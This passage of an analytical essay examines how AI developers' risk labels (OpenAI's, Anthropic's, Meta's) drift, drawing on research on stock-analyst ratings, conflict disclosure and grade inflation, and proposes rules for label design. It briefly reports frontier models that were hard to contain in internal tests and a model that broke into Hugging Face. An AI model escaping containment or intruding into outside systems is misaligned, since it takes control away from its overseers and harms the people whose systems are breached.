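"But not negligible" works as a warning, because many readers would otherwise take "very low" to mean zero. "Low rather than very low" is also a warning, because it points out a change that readers could easily miss. One would not expect either phrase from a company trying to make its rating sound as mild as possible. The change from "very low" to "low" is also evidence against inflation, because Anthropic published a worse rating when it could have kept the old one and argued that the incidents behind the change were minor.

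The size of the change is much less clear. When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February, it wrote that they would "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are words. If "very low" meant one chance in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 500, the risk has doubled. If "low" meant one in 50, the risk is 20 times as high. Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of the words, and people attach very different numbers to such phrases. The words rank the two ratings but don't measure the gap between them, and they don't indicate how much worse the evidence would have to be before Anthropic wrote "moderate".

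All three ratings are still at the mild end of the scale, as the theory of incentives predicts for residual risk. That prediction is hard to test, because an honest company that released only models it believed to be safe would have the same record. METR's agreement with the August rating is some evidence that the ratings are honest.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

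Anthropic's "low" rating in August and the fears Axios reported can both be accurate, because the rating concerned models that Anthropic had already deployed and Axios was describing unreleased ones. The contrast shows how quickly a rating can stop applying to the models that most worry the people who build them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company's next risk report is due by February 2027, and the employees who receive the unredacted version can compare its wording with what they have seen.

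## Whether readers correct for biased labels

A lenient label does little harm to readers who know how lenient its issuer is. If a developer calls nearly every model "low" risk, customers who know this can give the word little weight. Correcting a label for its issuer's known bias is called debiasing. In the standard cheap-talk model every reader does this, while in Kartik and colleagues' version some readers believe whatever they are told. Stock markets give the best evidence on which assumption is more realistic, because exchanges record any trades investors make after reading a rating.

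### What traders did after a "buy" or a "hold"

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' ratings. The working-paper version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, covers ratings from October 1993 to December 2002, but its main tests stop in July 2001, before scandals about analysts were widely reported. Only about 4.5% of these ratings were "sell" or "strong sell". Negative ratings were even rarer among "affiliated" analysts, whose employers managed share or bond sales for the companies they rated. Fewer than 250 of their roughly 11,000 ratings were negative.

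The exchange's records do not identify traders, so the two economists used trade size as a substitute. They treated trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds, and left out those in between. The cut-offs came from a three-month sample from 1990–91 in which researchers knew who had made each trade.

For each stock, day and group of traders, they then calculated

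trade imbalance = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells).

A trade counts here as a "buy" if the buyer demanded immediate execution and as a "sell" if the seller did. If buyers started 60 of a day's 100 small trades and sellers started 40, the imbalance is 0.2. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared each imbalance with the usual one for that stock, year and group, so a positive result meant the group was unusually eager to buy. They looked at the day of the rating and the next trading day.

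| Rating from an unaffiliated analyst | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders in effect moved each favourable rating down a step, treating "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", while small traders took the ratings literally. Large traders discounted "buy" and "strong buy" even further when the analyst was affiliated, but small traders did not. Small traders did sell more heavily after a "strong sell" from an affiliated analyst, but there were only 27 of those ratings.

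A portfolio that took the ratings literally, buying on every "buy" and selling on every "sell", trailed the market over the following year by 4.5% if it followed unaffiliated analysts and by 17.8% if it followed affiliated ones. The second figure probably exaggerates the cost of bad advice, because affiliated analysts rate companies that have recently sold shares, and such companies often do badly anyway. Among those companies alone, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over the year and following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8%. Buying every stock regardless of rating returned 15.8%, about four percentage points more than following affiliated analysts.

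### How much the trading records can show

Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out took some effort. That could explain why they treated the two groups alike, but not why they took "buy" and "hold" literally in general, when anyone who followed ratings could see that hardly any were negative. They could also have turned to the 105 of 382 brokers in the sample that never managed share sales. Buying on those brokers' favourable ratings trailed the market by only 0.2% over a year, yet small traders responded to them less strongly than to other brokers' ratings.

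Malmendier and Shanthikumar found no sign of another possible explanation, that large traders heard the news early and had finished buying by the time a "buy" came out. Large trades peaked on the day of the rating, and large traders did not trade in the expected direction during the week before.

Using trade size to tell individuals from institutions is a more serious weakness, because institutions can split a large order into small ones and rich individuals can place large ones. In a later paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar treat the method as reliable only until about 2000. This casts doubt on the most hopeful result in their earlier work, that small traders began to sell on "hold" from May 2002, after months of news about dishonest analysts. They concluded that small investors had learned to discount the ratings because of vivid scandals,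 having failed to do so when the only sign of bias was how lopsided the ratings were. But by then some of the "small" trades may have come from institutions, which had been selling on "hold" all along.

The records also can't show how many small investors took the ratings literally, because someone who recognized a "buy" rating as biased and did nothing made no trade to record. The results show that enough investors took the ratings literally to change the overall balance of trading, but not that most did.

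A 2007 study by Mikhail, Walther and Willis also compared large and small trades, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite its results as consistent with theirs. Large traders traded more when an analyst changed an earnings forecast by a larger amount, while the volume of small trades did not depend on the size of the change. Small investors seemed to notice that an analyst had published something without weighing how much the forecast had changed. This is useful support, but it isn't fully independent, because the study also uses trade size to identify small investors.

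Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that institutions have advantages in reading stock ratings because their staff specialise, make similar decisions repeatedly, soon see the results and lose clients if they do badly. Professionals who read AI labels, such as a bank's security team, also specialise, but they may never learn whether a "low" label was right. Even expert readers may therefore correct for bias in AI labels less well than pension funds did for stock ratings.

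Competition among analysts didn't protect small investors either. Affiliated analysts' ratings were further above the average when more analysts covered the stock. The economists couldn't determine why, because heavily covered companies differ from others in many ways.

### Different messages for different readers

Analysts usually publish both a rating and an earnings forecast for a company, and comparing the two can help show whether a generous rating is sincere. Analysts who sincerely overestimate a company should be too optimistic in both, while those who want to please the company and attract small investors have reason to inflate only the rating. Small investors act more on ratings than on the content of forecasts, and managers like a low forecast shortly before they announce results because the company can then beat it.

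Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this in *Two Tongues* (revised 2014) using ratings and forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same stock on the same day. They measured how far each was above or below the average of other analysts. When analysts had no banking tie to the company, a more optimistic rating came with a slightly more optimistic forecast, although the link was weak enough to be chance. When they had a tie, a rating one standard deviation more optimistic came with a forecast 59% more pessimistic than their average. The main sample included only analysts who had ties to some companies and not to others, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group being more pessimistic by nature.

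The economists then subtracted each analyst's optimism in the forecast from their optimism in the rating. The difference was positive in 56% of cases, which they took as a sign that deliberate distortion was widespread. That figure is weak evidence, because random differences would make about half the results positive. The persistence of the behaviour is more convincing. Analysts who had been more optimistic in the rating than in the forecast were also more optimistic in their next rating of the same stock in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the rest.

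This apparently did analysts little harm. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Xing and Li, 2019) found that it made their forecasts less accurate but helped them stay at the same firm.

Readers of AI labels can make a similar comparison, because a developer may describe the same model in a launch post for the public, a system card for specialists and a share prospectus for investors. If the launch post is consistently more reassuring than the other two, readers should trust its wording less. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in a prospectus amendment but apparently not in its newsroom. One such gap doesn't show an intention to mislead, and a repeated pattern would be better evidence, as with the analysts.

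### Whether it helps to disclose a conflict of interest

OpenAI rates its own models, and this conflict of interest is public. Experiments on advice suggest that readers who know about the conflict still correct for it too little.

In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, volunteers called estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had better information about the jar sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, the advisers who were paid more for high guesses had to disclose this to the estimator.

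In the experiment, advisers earned more when they disclosed their conflict of interest than when they didn't, and estimators earned less. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) explains that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Suppose an adviser would normally overstate the value by $3 but overstates it by $7 after disclosure, and the estimator subtracts $2 for the known bias. The estimate ends up $5 too high instead of $3.

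Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that one reason was that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, although a smaller group became more restrained because they feared that readers would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. Another reason was that disclosure made bias seem more acceptable, as people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. A similar experiment with house prices produced much the same losses as the one with coin jars.

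Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much as the other's. About 92% of people in a pilot test preferred the better one. When an adviser who stood to gain recommended the worse one, 52% of people took the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had told them. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, because that would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when people could choose in private. Most people read system cards in private, so this pressure probably matters only to those who deal with a developer face to face, such as regulators or outside testers who want to be invited back.

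*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. It did so when readers got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect, when readers could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers often knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so any advice outside that range was plainly a lie. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their advice, and many of them did believe it.

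Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is a good one, and it helps to sort AI labels into two kinds. A developer's judgement that the remaining risk is "low" is like the advice in the coin-jar experiment, because nobody can prove that the developer didn't believe it. A capability label with a published pass mark and score is more like the advice in the later experiments, because readers can see whether the developer broke its own rule. Knowing about the conflict of interest should therefore help readers more with the second kind of label.

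Reputation alone may not be enough. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Studies of doctors who take money from drug companies also have mixed results. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, according to research that Deck and Tracy review, but a federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Where these laws worked, they did so at least partly by changing what doctors and companies did, which is different from making patients better at discounting advice. Loewenstein and colleagues note the same tendency in research on health and safety warnings, and brokers reacted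 similarly when they had to publish the distribution of their ratings.

### What readers hear in "very unlikely"

Even an unbiased label can mislead if the reader and the writer attach different numbers to it. The best-known evidence comes from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

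Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentence included the numerical range. In earlier work in the United States, Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

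If people read AI risk reports in the same way, they will tend to take "very unlikely" to mean a higher risk than the developer intended. This could partly cancel out a developer's leniency, but only by luck, and it could also overcorrect. Suppose a developer writes "very unlikely" for a risk it puts at 2%, the true risk is 10%, and the reader takes the phrase to mean 20%. The reader's estimate is then twice the true risk. The pull towards 50% also makes labels harder to tell apart. Suppose readers take "very unlikely" to mean 20% and "unlikely" to mean 30%. If a developer changes its label from the first to the second to report a fivefold rise in risk, readers will think the risk has risen by only half.

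Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" could have the same problem. Readers who already fear AI companies and readers who already trust them will probably disagree about how large the change was.

### How to discount a label

A reader can correct for a label's bias by estimating how often its issuer uses it for dangerous cases and for safer ones. Suppose that 20% of leading models are severely risky. A candid developer calls 10% of the severely risky models "low" by mistake, along with 90% of the others. A lenient developer calls 50% of the severely risky models "low" and 95% of the others. The table shows the results if each developer rates 100 models.

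| | Candid developer | Lenient developer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe models called "low" | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other models called "low" | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| **Chance that a "low" model is severe** | 2 of 74, or 2.7% | 10 of 86, or 11.6% |
| Severe models given a worse label | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other models given a worse label | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| **Chance that a model with a worse label is severe** | 18 of 26, or 69% | 10 of 14, or 71% |

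In general, if *p* is the share of all models that are severe, *s* the share of severe models called "low" and *m* the share of other models called "low", then

chance that a "low" model is severe = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

The lenient developer's "low" is still informative, because it lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 11.6%. But a reader who mistakes the lenient developer for the candid one will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four. Readers who think the two kinds of developer are equally likely can pool the columns, which gives 12 severe models among 160 called "low", or 7.5%.

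An unfavorable label needs almost no correction, because it means about the same from either developer. The lenient developer fails to give it to half of the severe models, but also rarely gives it to a model that doesn't deserve it. Large traders treated analysts' ratings roughly this way, discounting "buy" and "hold" but taking "sell" literally.

This holds only if the developer wants to avoid the worse label. A developer that uses severe capability ratings as advertising might give them to all 20 severe models and 20 of the other 80. Its severe label would then be right only half the time. Readers should therefore accept an admission of high residual risk more readily than a claim of extraordinary capability, unless the claim comes with test results that outsiders have checked.

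The starting figure, the share of models that are severely risky, matters as much as the developer's habits. If models become more capable and that share rises to 40%, a model rated "low" has a 6.9% chance of being severely risky if the candid developer rated it, and a 26% chance if the lenient one did. Both chances have more than doubled, even though neither developer has changed how it rates severe or safer models. A reader who learned to trust a developer's labels in 2024 therefore can't assume that the same trust is safe in 2026.

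The hardest number to find is the share of severe models that a developer calls "low", since someone has to identify the severe models without using the developer's label. Back-grading and outside tests can give a rough estimate. Without one, a reader can calculate how large that share could be before the "low" label became too unreliable to use. Suppose a hospital will accept at most a 10% chance that a model labeled "low" is severely risky. If 20% of models are severe and the developer calls 95% of the others "low", it could also call up to about 42% of the severe ones "low" without exceeding the hospital's limit. The hospital then has to judge only whether the developer is likely to miss more than that.

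### What is known about readers of AI labels

No published experiment or survey seems to have measured whether readers correct AI risk labels for the developer's interest in them. Surveys of trust in AI companies don't measure this, because people may distrust a company and still take its label at face value, as the people choosing dice did with advice they distrusted.

The evidence consists of scattered misreadings. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that advises companies on security, published a note that described OpenAI's framework as having four levels, 16 months after OpenAI had dropped two of them, Low and Medium. This error may lead readers to assume that a model not rated High has been found to be Medium or Low.

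The newsletter that described Google's "recommended" security standard as a commitment is another example. Both errors came from people who write about these documents for others, so less specialised readers may well do worse. But a few published mistakes can't show how common misreading is, especially since mistakes are easier to find than correct readings. These mistakes are also about what the labels mean, and a reader who knows every definition could still fail to allow for the developer's bias.

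An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would show people a short description of a model labeled "low risk" and randomly vary whether the label came from the developer or an independent laboratory. They would also vary the issuer's record, telling some people that it had called 2 of 20 severe models "low" and others that it had called 10 of 20 "low", with the other figures as in the table above. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model was severely risky.

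The right answers would be 2.7% for the candid record and 11.6% for the lenient one. If people gave about the same estimate for both, they would be ignoring the record. If they gave a higher estimate whenever the label came from a developer, even with an identical record, they would be reacting to who issued the label. The researchers should also test severe labels, because people who dismiss "Critical" as marketing make the serious mistake of lowering their estimates too far.

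People's estimates on a questionnaire may not match what they do, so the researchers should also ask them to make a decision involving money, such as how much to spend on extra protection before using the model. The researchers would need to recruit security staff, journalists and officials as well as ordinary users, because the trading evidence suggests that experts and amateurs interpret the same word differently.

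Customers' behaviour could provide a second test, as trades did for analysts' ratings. When a developer changes a model's label, researchers could look at whether customers tighten their controls on the model, delay using it or switch to another. They would have to separate the label's effect from that of other news, which would be difficult in a case like Astra's, where the label, the paused work and the break-in at Hugging Face all became public within a few weeks. The label's effect would be easier to isolate after a quiet change, such as Anthropic's from "very low" to "low", if enough customers noticed it.

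## How to write risk labels that keep their meaning

Readers often fail to correct for a label's bias, so developers have to address it mainly when they design the scale. Seven rules would make drift harder to hide, though each has a drawback and a determined developer could get around any of them.

### Rate capability, safeguards and remaining risk separately

One word can't describe a model's capability, safeguards and remaining risk, because these change independently. Meta's "moderate" label now covers models that lack a dangerous ability and models that have it behind safeguards. Under the first rule, Meta would rate the second kind "high" for capability, judge its safeguards separately, and rate the remaining risk on its own. This prevents the kind of definition drift that "ASL-3" went through.

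Three ratings are harder to remember than one, and a developer could publish all three but mention only the mildest in its launch post. FINRA's old rule for stock analysts, *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, dealt with a similar problem by requiring brokers to put their disclosures on a report's front page, or to state there where to find them. A developer could likewise give all three ratings wherever it gives one.

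### Tie each level to something outsiders can observe

Two people who apply a definition to the same evidence should reach the same answer. "Significantly helps attackers" is too vague to pass this test, but "breaks into at least ten of these 20 systems without human help, in at most five attempts of 48 hours each" is specific enough. The limits on time and attempts belong in the definition because a developer could otherwise lower a model's score by giving it fewer tries. A definition this specific guards against evidence drift. It also makes softening easier to spot, because the number stays the same even if people describe the result in milder words.

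Specific tests become less reliable over time, however. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the description of a software flaw from 2023 and the code that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw but succeeded with a different one, from 2024, that it had memorized. The benchmark gives full credit for any method that takes control of the program, so part of Astra's perfect score came from memory. A developer could also make its model look less capable by choosing tests on which it happens to do badly.

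Labels for the risk that remains after safeguards can be defined by probability ranges. "Low" could mean a 0.1% to 1% chance that the model contributes to a disaster of a stated size over the next six months. People understood the UN climate panel's phrases for probability better when the numbers appeared beside them. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at Oxford, suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 50 deaths both come to five expected deaths. Many people would want different precautions against those two risks, so a label should give both the probability and the severity.

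Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe well, and a developer can choose a range so wide that it will never be wrong. One remedy is to add forecasts of events that happen often. For example, a developer might predict that outside testers will find between two and five ways past its safeguards in the next three months. If it makes 20 such forecasts and is 80% confident in each, about 16 should come true. If only eight do, readers have good reason to doubt its estimate for catastrophes too.

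### Keep at least one level above every current model

A scale becomes compressed once the strongest models have all reached the top. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act, has a rule against this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must define tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions.

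OpenAI appears to have run out of cybersecurity levels, because its Preparedness Framework and separate legal framework both stop at the level Astra has reached. Unless OpenAI has added a tier since May 2026, a much more dangerous model would get the same rating as Astra on both scales. The Code lets companies use alternatives to tiers for some risks, but it requires tiers for a short list of risks that includes cyberattacks.

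It is difficult to describe an ability that no model has yet shown. Anthropic kept the name ASL-4 on its scale for more than two years but never defined it in detail. A developer can also technically satisfy the rule with an absurd top level, such as "can disable every computer on Earth". The required forecast offers some protection against this, because a company that doesn't expect to reach its next level for 30 years has in effect admitted that the level is useless.

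Developers should add new levels above the existing ones and keep the old names where they are. If a developer adds "Extreme" and moves the other labels down a step to make room, a risk that was rated Critical is now rated High, which is definition drift.

### Freeze each version, and back-grade models when it changes

A label should include the version of the rules used to assign it, as in "Critical (version 2)". When the rules change, the developer should use the new rules to regrade every model still on sale and publish the results. Definitions and tests can still drift, but readers will be able to see how far.

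The freeze has to cover scoring as well as wording. After it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised results slightly. It also replaced the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, which did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. Both changes seem sensible, and OpenAI disclosed them. But anyone who compares the scores in Sol's original system card with those in Astra's will be comparing results produced under different rules.

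Back-grading takes computing time and requires the developer to keep old models and tests in working order. A developer could also cheat by running an old model carelessly, so that the new model's label seems justified by comparison, or by back-grading only the models whose labels would stay the same.

Developers sometimes drop a whole risk category, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Under an old FINRA rule, a stockbroker that stopped covering a company had to announce this and publish a last report with a final rating, unless that was impracticable. Similarly, a developer that drops a category could give each of its current models a final rating in it. This would discourage developers from dropping a category just before a model scores badly.

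### Publish a reason for each change

California already requires this in part. Under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Under the same section, the developer must also review the framework at least once a year.

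The law leaves two gaps. First, it does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer first judges whether a change counts. Barrow's hypothetical developer might call a move from ten break-ins to 18 a routine update to its tests. Second, the law gives developers 30 days to explain a change. A developer could loosen a pass mark on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and explain the change on 30 March, too late to affect the release.

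California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban may therefore apply to a developer that labels a risk "low" while believing it is high, but probably not to one that is merely lenient. A developer that blacks out part of a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

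The European Commission's Code is stricter and requires companies to explain every update in a changelog, with a version number, a date and how and why the framework changed. Companies must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, though the public may see only a summary.

Reasons take little effort to write, so developers can also satisfy the rule with empty ones. In a good entry in the change log for Astra's system card, dated 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test and explained that it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. In a weaker entry, dated 9 September, it removed a chart "to reduce confusion" without recording what the chart had shown. A useful notice would give the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the name of every current or planned model whose label changes as a result. The list of models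 is the hardest part to fudge, and it would have exposed the change that moved Cobb, Barrow's hypothetical successor, from Critical to High.

### Fix the consequence before testing the model

Developers are most tempted by consequence drift once they know that a label will delay a particular product. Under the sixth rule, they therefore write down what each level requires before they see any results. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the EU's tiers because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

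The EU's Code asks only for a "high-level description" of the safeguards each tier needs, which can be very loose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company's two levels "map to specific operational commitments", but nobody can check in advance what its duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk will involve. People can check a consequence such as "No general release until outside testers have spent six weeks attacking the safeguards".

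The rule should also cover the conditions that would end a mild label. The European Commission has companies describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Few readers will look for these in a long report, so a developer should print them beside the label, such as "this rating lapses if anyone steals a copy of the model".

Of the seven rules, this one places the greatest burden on developers. It gives a developer more reason to avoid a severe label, perhaps by testing half-heartedly. It therefore works only if the label's definition already sets the number of attempts and the time allowed. A consequence written in January may also be wrong for a model that arrives in July. The developer should then be free to depart from that consequence, as long as it publishes within days what the rule required, what it did instead and why.

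### Publish a distribution table

A distribution table for AI labels could look like the one below, which covers nine OpenAI models: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra from 2026. The count is partial, and outside cybersecurity it includes only Astra for 2026. The two 2025 models count as below High in cybersecurity because OpenAI first applied that label there in February 2026. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution.

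| Area and year | Models | Below High | High | Critical | Released | Precautionary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 100% | Unclear |
| Biology, 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Biology, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| AI self-improvement, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

One cell is unclear because OpenAI "treated" several of these models as High in cybersecurity, a phrase it uses both for precautions and for firm findings. Models from before April 2025 would need a separate table because OpenAI had four levels then.

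A reader can learn much less from this table than from a broker's. When a broker with 500 rated stocks changes one rating, its percentages move by 0.2 points, but one model more or less at Critical would move OpenAI's cybersecurity figures by 14 points. The shift from "all below High" to "all High or Critical" within a year is also consistent with honest ratings of fast-improving models. The releases column is 100% by construction, because OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, so a model it holds back never enters the count. The model that broke into Hugging Face is missing because it was unreleased at the time. A developer should therefore include every large model it has trained, whether or not anyone outside can use it.

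The table would be more informative if it included near misses. OpenAI rates both Sol and Astra below Critical in biology, but the gap between the models' scores and the pass marks changed more on some of the tests for that level than on others.

| Test for Critical | Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging prediction | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
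| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The gap on protein function shrank by a third from one model to the next, while the other two gaps hardly changed. The label "Below Critical" does not show this difference. A developer could still have few near misses by setting the pass marks very high, so the marks also need to stay fixed.

The table should also record overruled recommendations. OpenAI, for example, could publish how often its leaders chose a milder label or weaker safeguards than its Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Any count above zero would be informative, but a zero would be hard to interpret because staff who know that these decisions are counted may soften their advice beforehand.

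The closest equivalent to a broker's figures for banking clients is probably the share of models that already had a launch date when the committee rated them. This table has no direct match for those figures because developers rate only their own models.

### The warning from Cornell

Publishing a distribution can change the behaviour it describes. In April 1996 Cornell University's Faculty Senate voted to publish the median grade of each course online and print it on students' transcripts. According to *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009), the university hoped this would encourage students to take courses with lower medians, since employers would see that a B in a hard course was a good result. But for the first decade Cornell published the medians only online, so students could find out which courses were lenient, but their transcripts didn't show it.

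Bar and Zussman (2005) studied more than 800,000 grades from Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences between 1990 and 2004 in an earlier working paper, *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*. A course's past median grade had no clear effect on enrollment before the medians went online, but afterwards courses with higher medians attracted more students. Visits to the web page peaked just before and during registration, which suggests that students were using it to choose courses. The most able students were less drawn to lenient courses than other students were.

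In their model, this raises the average grade. Two courses have median grades of 0.875 and 0.625 on a scale that ends at 1. If students know nothing about the grading, half take each course and the average grade is 0.75. Once everyone knows the medians, about 65% take the lenient course and the average rises to 0.79, although neither teacher has changed anything. Three-quarters of the weakest students choose the lenient course, while the very strongest, who would get top marks in either, still divide evenly.

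According to *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* (2024), a student opinion article in The Cornell Daily Sun, Cornell added median grades to transcripts in 2008, took them off its website in 2011 and voted in December 2023 to remove them from transcripts too.

Some buyers of AI would probably use a distribution table the way Cornell's students used the medians. A company whose rules allow it to buy only "low risk" models could look up which developer gives that label most freely. If enough buyers did this, a larger share of the models in use would carry mild labels, even if no developer lowered its standards.

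Developers would read each other's tables too. *Information and Inflation*, a study of Occidental College in California, found that after the college began telling its instructors the average grades across campus, courses that had graded below the average raised their grades by 0.08 points more than the others did. A strict developer that learns its rivals call most of their models "low" might become more lenient in the same way.

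These are reasons to design the table carefully, not to keep it secret. Cornell's mistake was to inform the people choosing courses but not the people reading grades. A developer should therefore print the distribution next to each label, as brokers must in each report, so that everyone who sees "low" also sees how often the developer uses it. Even that may not be enough. *Putting grades in context*, by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, showed with a later model that such policies can make some transcripts less informative.

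### Why a cap would not work

Some colleges went further and limited high grades directly. From autumn 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts told teachers that the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses should not exceed 3.33, or a B+. Science departments and economics were already below that, so *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) could compare the departments that had to cut their grades with those that didn't.

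The cap reduced compression. In the affected departments, average grades fell by about 0.17 points relative to the other departments, and the share of straight As fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Teachers gave more Bs, but the number of very low grades hardly rose. But the affected departments' enrolments also fell by about 19% relative to the others and their number of majors by about 30%, and students gave their professors worse ratings. From spring 2006, average grades in these departments rose slightly above the limit.

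In 2004, Princeton set a looser target of no more than 35% As among each department's grades. It never quite met the target, and As still made up 41.8% of grades in 2010–13, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The faculty dropped the target in 2014 after a committee found that people too often mistook it for a quota. The committee also found that grades had begun to fall a year before the policy started, according to Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014). Analysts' "buy" ratings also began to decline before the disclosure rule.

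Without the target, grades rose again. A-range grades made up 66.7% of Princeton's grades in 2024–25, up from 47.9% in 2002–03, according to The Daily Princetonian's *As peer institutions consider changes, ‘no plans’ to cap A grades* (2026). Clarence Rowley, who chaired the 2014 committee, said in *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) that the committee may have been too optimistic in leaving the matter to departments. An economics professor replied that students now have better resources and hand in better work. Readers of AI labels have the same difficulty separating drift from real change.

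A cap suits grades better than risk labels, because one purpose of a grade is to rank students against each other. If a regulator allowed a developer to label only half of its models "low" risk, and six of its ten models were low-risk, the developer would have to overstate the risk of one of them. A limit on "Critical" would be worse, since it would force the developer to understate the danger of any critical models beyond the limit.

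A better option is to keep an AI label's fixed definition and add a rank, such as the model's place among the ten most recent leading models on an outside test. The rank would still distinguish flagship models if all of them were rated Critical from now on. The idea comes from Harvard's new grading policy. In May 2026 its faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades to 20% of the students in a course plus four, starting in autumn 2027. In a separate vote, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, it adopted an internal percentile rank for awarding honours.

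### Whether fixed labels punish learning

Developers are still working out how to measure these dangers, and strict rules might discourage them from improving their methods. OpenAI, for example, expects to change its pass marks for Critical in biology. If developers have to regrade earlier results, publish a reason and face headlines about weakened rules every time they change a test, they may prefer to keep a bad one. Anthropic dropped its fixed lists of safeguards partly because it had a similar worry about rigidity.

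Most of the rules still let a developer replace a definition as soon as it proves wrong, provided that the old version stays public and readers can see which labels are affected. If the developer is making the change because it has learned something, it should find the reason easy to write. The EU's Code requires companies both to keep their frameworks up to date and to log how and why they changed them.

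The objection is stronger against fixing consequences in advance, because a bad plan can waste months of work or direct effort to the wrong protection. Letting developers publicly depart from the plan reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fixing consequences in advance still seems worthwhile, because a published departure at least shows readers that the developer changed course after seeing its results.

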